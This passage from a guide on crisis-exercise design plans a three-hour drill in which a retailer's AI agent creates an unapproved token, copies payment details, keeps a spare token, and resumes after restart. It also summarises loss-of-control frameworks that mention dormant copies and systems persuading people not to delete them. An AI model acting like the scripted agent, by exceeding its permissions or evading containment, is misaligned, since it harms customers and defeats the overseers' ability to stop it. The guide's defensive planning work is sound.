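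| Grance and colleagues | Check the plan, people's roles and the links between teams | Preferably short | People whose work the primary objective tests |
| UK Resilience Academy | Derived from the aim; a "master question" sums up the problem | Driven by the objectives | A primary audience, without which the exercise has no purpose, and secondary ones |

Grance and colleagues prefer a short scenario because players given a long one often spend more time analysing the story than working on the objectives. Under the British guidance, the level of realism depends on the exercise's aim. An exercise about an accident at a particular airport needs a scenario that accurately reflects that airport, but one that practises general crisis procedures needs only a believable story. In a containment drill, the agent's access and the staff's tools should match the real ones, but the rest of the story can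 be simple.

The sample exercise in the British guidance is inconsistent with the guidance's own best advice. It has four objectives: to test whether a crisis centre can run at full capacity for 48 hours, rehearse its staff, improve their understanding of an environmental disaster, and identify lessons. Planners who copied it would be teaching and testing the same people at once. The chapter on stress tests, in which players respond to an opposing side over several turns, is stricter. Planners should state what the exercise leaves out, be willing to limit its scope, and run further games for other objectives if necessary.

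The World Organisation for Animal Health, which helps countries prepare for animal disease, gives similar warnings in a 2026 slide presentation, *Common pitfalls and how to avoid them*. The slides list 20 mistakes, starting with objectives that are vague, too numerous or impossible to measure. They attribute this to planners not tying objectives to capabilities, and recommend setting a few specific ones. The list also includes scope creep and letting an exercise turn into a seminar. The slides contain no data on how common these mistakes are or how much harm they do. Their agreement with the other guidance is also weak evidence that the warnings are right, since all of these organisations may be repeating the same professional tradition.

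### Whether to teach or to test

Dausey and colleagues' experience with public health exercises suggests that planners should decide whether a drill is for training or evaluation before they brief the facilitator. In an evaluation, the controller should answer only questions that a real colleague or computer system could answer at that moment.

The contingency injects described in *HSEEP* can blur this distinction. If players fail to take an expected action, the controller can send one to give them another chance to meet the objective. This can rescue a stalled exercise, but in an evaluation it also works as a hint. For example, if nobody looks for a second token until a simulated colleague asks about one, the observers should record that the team found it only after a prompt.

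Grance and colleagues recommend that staff learn their roles before an exercise and talk through the plan in a tabletop before carrying it out. The retailer could teach the plan a week ahead, run the drill without help, and resume teaching in the debrief.

The drill also has to include whoever can make the decision. According to Grance and colleagues, senior staff should take part if the main objective concerns decisions, and operational staff if it concerns procedures. A containment drill needs both if the engineer who can stop the agent must first get a manager's approval. Grance and colleagues recommend that each group practise separately before the two practise together.

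Sending a deputy without authority would spoil the drill, because play would stop when the deputy had to check with the manager. If the manager can't attend, the company should postpone the drill or formally give the deputy the power to decide. The deputy may need that power anyway, in case the manager is on a plane when a real incident begins.

Even in a joint drill, the groups may need different tasks. Howard Foard, who runs exercises at Booz Allen, a technology company that sells them, gave Hurley two sample objectives for a ransomware attack. The technical team practises the documented response and notes where it improvises, while executives decide whether to pay the ransom. If one session includes both objectives, its planners still have to decide which is primary.

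### What a loss-of-control drill should test

Recent frameworks for responding to loss of control can help planners choose which capability to test. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that AI developers set out and regularly practise how to escalate an incident, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. A drill could therefore test whether staff recognise when they should act and whether they can act in time.

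*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides an incident into detection, verification, containment, threat neutralisation and recovery. Containment stops the system from operating freely, and neutralisation removes the threat. Responders have to neutralise the threat before they relax containment, or the danger returns. A hostile system might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices or talk people out of deleting it. A drill that ends when someone presses the stop button would not test how responders handle these problems.

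Gruetzemacher also separates accidents from incidents in which an AI system intentionally works against human control. For accidents, he proposes circuit-breakers, which are preset automatic interventions like the trading halts used when a stock market falls sharply. For intentional incidents, he proposes a planned series of increasingly strong measures that people authorise, because an AI adversary can adapt.

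The retailer's staff wouldn't know at first what kind of incident they were facing, much as RAND's players did not know who had attacked Los Angeles. The drill should therefore hide the cause and show whether staff can cut off the agent without knowing what went wrong. Engineers should test the automatic cut-off separately. Grance and colleagues reserve the word "test" for checking whether a system works, and use "exercise" for people and plans. Two engineers can time the cut-off without a manager or a scenario.

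The frameworks mostly cover much larger disasters. Gruetzemacher considers only incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and his most drastic measures include shutting down power supplies. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, would probably class the retailer's incident as a "deviation", which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Their more serious categories are bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult to contain, and strict loss of control, such as human extinction. A company can rehearse a deviation from start to finish, but it can rehearse only its own part in a larger incident.

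Stix and colleagues are more directly useful for writing the scenario. They examine an AI system's deployment context, its affordances (the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world) and its permissions (what people have authorised it to do with them). The retailer's planners can list their agent's affordances and permissions and look for gaps between the two. If the agent can create access tokens but isn't permitted to, the planners have found a realistic way for it to exceed its authority, and a fault they could fix before the drill.

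These frameworks are based on argument and reviews of earlier work, since nobody has experienced a catastrophic loss of control. Planners can use their questions without treating the proposed steps as proven. The retailer's drill starts with an alert and ends before full recovery, so it doesn't test detection or the whole recovery process. The planners should state these limits in the scope, so that nobody later takes a good result as evidence that the monitoring works.

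### A three-hour drill on an agent that exceeds its authority

The retailer first plans a session for 14 players, including press officers, lobbyists and policy staff. After a redesign, five people play. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| Activity | Overloaded agenda (minutes) | Redesigned agenda (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome and rules | 10 | 15 |
| Presentation of the response plan | 25 | 0 (training session a week earlier) |
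| Containment: decision, action and follow-up | 40 | 120 |
| Writing a press statement | 30 | 0 (separate session) |
| Briefing a regulator and politicians | 25 | 0 (separate session) |
| Trying out a new severity scale | 25 | 0 (afterwards, using the drill's records) |
| Debrief | 25 | 45 |
| Total | 180 | 180 |

In 40 minutes, the players could probably work out what was happening and order a shutdown, but they would not find out whether the shutdown was permanent. The extra 80 minutes give the agent time to start again if the players missed something.

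The drill mainly tests whether the night shift can contain the agent within 30 minutes of the first alert. The planners chose that limit because the agent would need about 30 minutes to copy all the payment details. Observers measure the time from the first alert to the agent's last unauthorised action, which reflects both how quickly and how thoroughly the team contains it. If the team stops the agent at minute 20 but it resumes copying at minute 45, the result is at least 45 minutes.

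The players are the duty manager (who can order a shutdown), the on-call engineer for the agent, the administrator who controls access, a security analyst and the on-call lawyer. A controller sends the injects, a simulator plays everyone outside the room, and two observers take notes. The drill runs in real time on a test copy of the retailer's systems, with invented customers and no outside connections.

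A scripted program plays the agent, so it behaves the same way for every shift. The players don't know that it has a spare token, or that a corrupted instruction in its saved task list makes it copy records whenever it restarts.

| Minute | Inject | Decision it forces | What observers record | Part of the primary objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An alert tells the engineer that the agent has created an unapproved token and is copying payment details to an outside account | Whether to wake the manager | Time of the call | Raising the alarm |
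| 5 | A colleague says it may be an approved backup, but the developer who would know is not answering | Whether to act before knowing the cause | Evidence the manager asks for | Deciding |
| 10 | Operations staff warn that a full stop will halt refunds and cost $20,000 an hour | Whether to stop the agent or only block the outside account | The order, its time and who gave it | Deciding |
| 15 | A journalist calls the manager about a leaked record | Whether to take the call or pass it on | Minutes until the next containment step | Cutting off access |
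| 20 | An insurer warns the lawyer that wiping the agent's server would destroy evidence | How to stop the agent and keep its logs | Any delay to the stop | Cutting off access |
| 45 | If the spare token still works, the agent uses it to copy more records | What else to cut off | Whether anyone had looked for other tokens | Cutting off access |
| 75 | The head of sales wants the agent running before the morning rush | Whether to restart it | Checks before a restart, and any copying after it | Keeping access cut off |

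The planners should test the injects beforehand, since WOAH warns that controllers can give players too much or too little information. Under *HSEEP*, if players act sooner than expected, the staff note the time and do not interrupt. The retailer's controller can drop an inject that no longer forces a decision, such as the insurer's warning if the team has already stopped the agent and saved its logs.

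The answer to the primary question is yes if the agent's last unauthorised action comes within 30 minutes and no if it comes later. The result is inconclusive if a hint or a technical fault might have changed the outcome.

A single pass is weak evidence, because a shift that could contain only half of such incidents would still have a 50 percent chance of passing. Even if five comparable shifts took the drill independently and all passed, the true success rate could be as low as 55 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. This calculation assumes that nobody tells the next shift about the spare token. A failure can be more informative, because the observers' notes may show which step went wrong.

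### Press, legal and political pressure

One objection to the redesigned drill is that real incidents also involve journalists, lawyers and politicians. A team that works well in a quiet room may do much worse under pressure from them. WOAH warns against having too many objectives, but it also counts overlooking political and community communication as a mistake. Betsy Soehren Jones, the consultant with the stuck lift, told Hurley that a hostile state would attack an electricity company during a storm, when the company is weakest.

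The objection is right about the pressure, but planners can include pressure as an inject without making the response to it an objective. The journalist's call is in the drill because it might distract the manager from the shutdown, so the observers record only whether it delays containment. The manager can pass the call to a simulated press office, and nobody has to draft a statement. The insurer's warning is more directly related to the primary objective because it affects how the team may stop the agent. If a government department relied on the agent, the planners could have an official ask the company to keep it running.

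A drill like this cannot show whether the press office can write an accurate statement or whether the lawyers know which regulator to notify. Those tasks need a separate session with its own primary question, such as whether the company can tell affected customers within 24 hours what happened. WOAH recommends designated spokespeople, rehearsed messages and monitoring for rumours, and practising these would easily fill an afternoon. Planners can base that session's scenario on the drill's records, which show how many customers' details the agent copied and what the company knew at each point.

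For some organisations, a misleading public statement may be a greater risk than a slow shutdown. They should make communication the target risk and reduce the technical incident to a few injects.

### A series of exercises and a report that answers the question

Splitting the session doesn't have to take more of the players' time. The overloaded version would take 14 people three hours, or 42 person-hours. In the redesigned series, five people spend an hour in training and three hours in the drill, or 20 person-hours. The duty manager and the nine people who left the drill then spend two hours on communication, which brings the total to 40. But the planners have to write a second scenario, and the manager has to find three dates. A small company might reasonably hold only the containment drill this year and the communication session next year.

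Policy staff can test the severity scale on the drill's records afterwards, so the test takes no time from the players. They will learn whether the scale gives a sensible rating, but not whether anyone could use it during a live incident in the middle of the night.

The after-action report should begin with the answer to the primary question. Grance and colleagues advise planners to set the evaluation criteria before the exercise. Doing so also makes it harder to lower the standard after a poor result. The UK Resilience Academy expects the report to assess whether the exercise achieved its objectives. The retailer's objective is to contain the agent within 30 minutes, so holding the drill is not enough to achieve it.

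The retailer's report might open: "No. The night shift revoked the first token after 22 minutes, but the agent resumed copying at minute 45 with a second one." It would then explain why nobody had looked for another token. Other findings, such as an outdated phone number for the lawyer, would go in a later section.

WOAH warns against overly positive reports and recommendations that nobody owns. A useful recommendation here would be for the access administrator to write, by a set date, a command that revokes every token the agent has created. The night shift would then repeat the drill with the spare access hidden somewhere else, because players who remembered where the token was could pass without searching.
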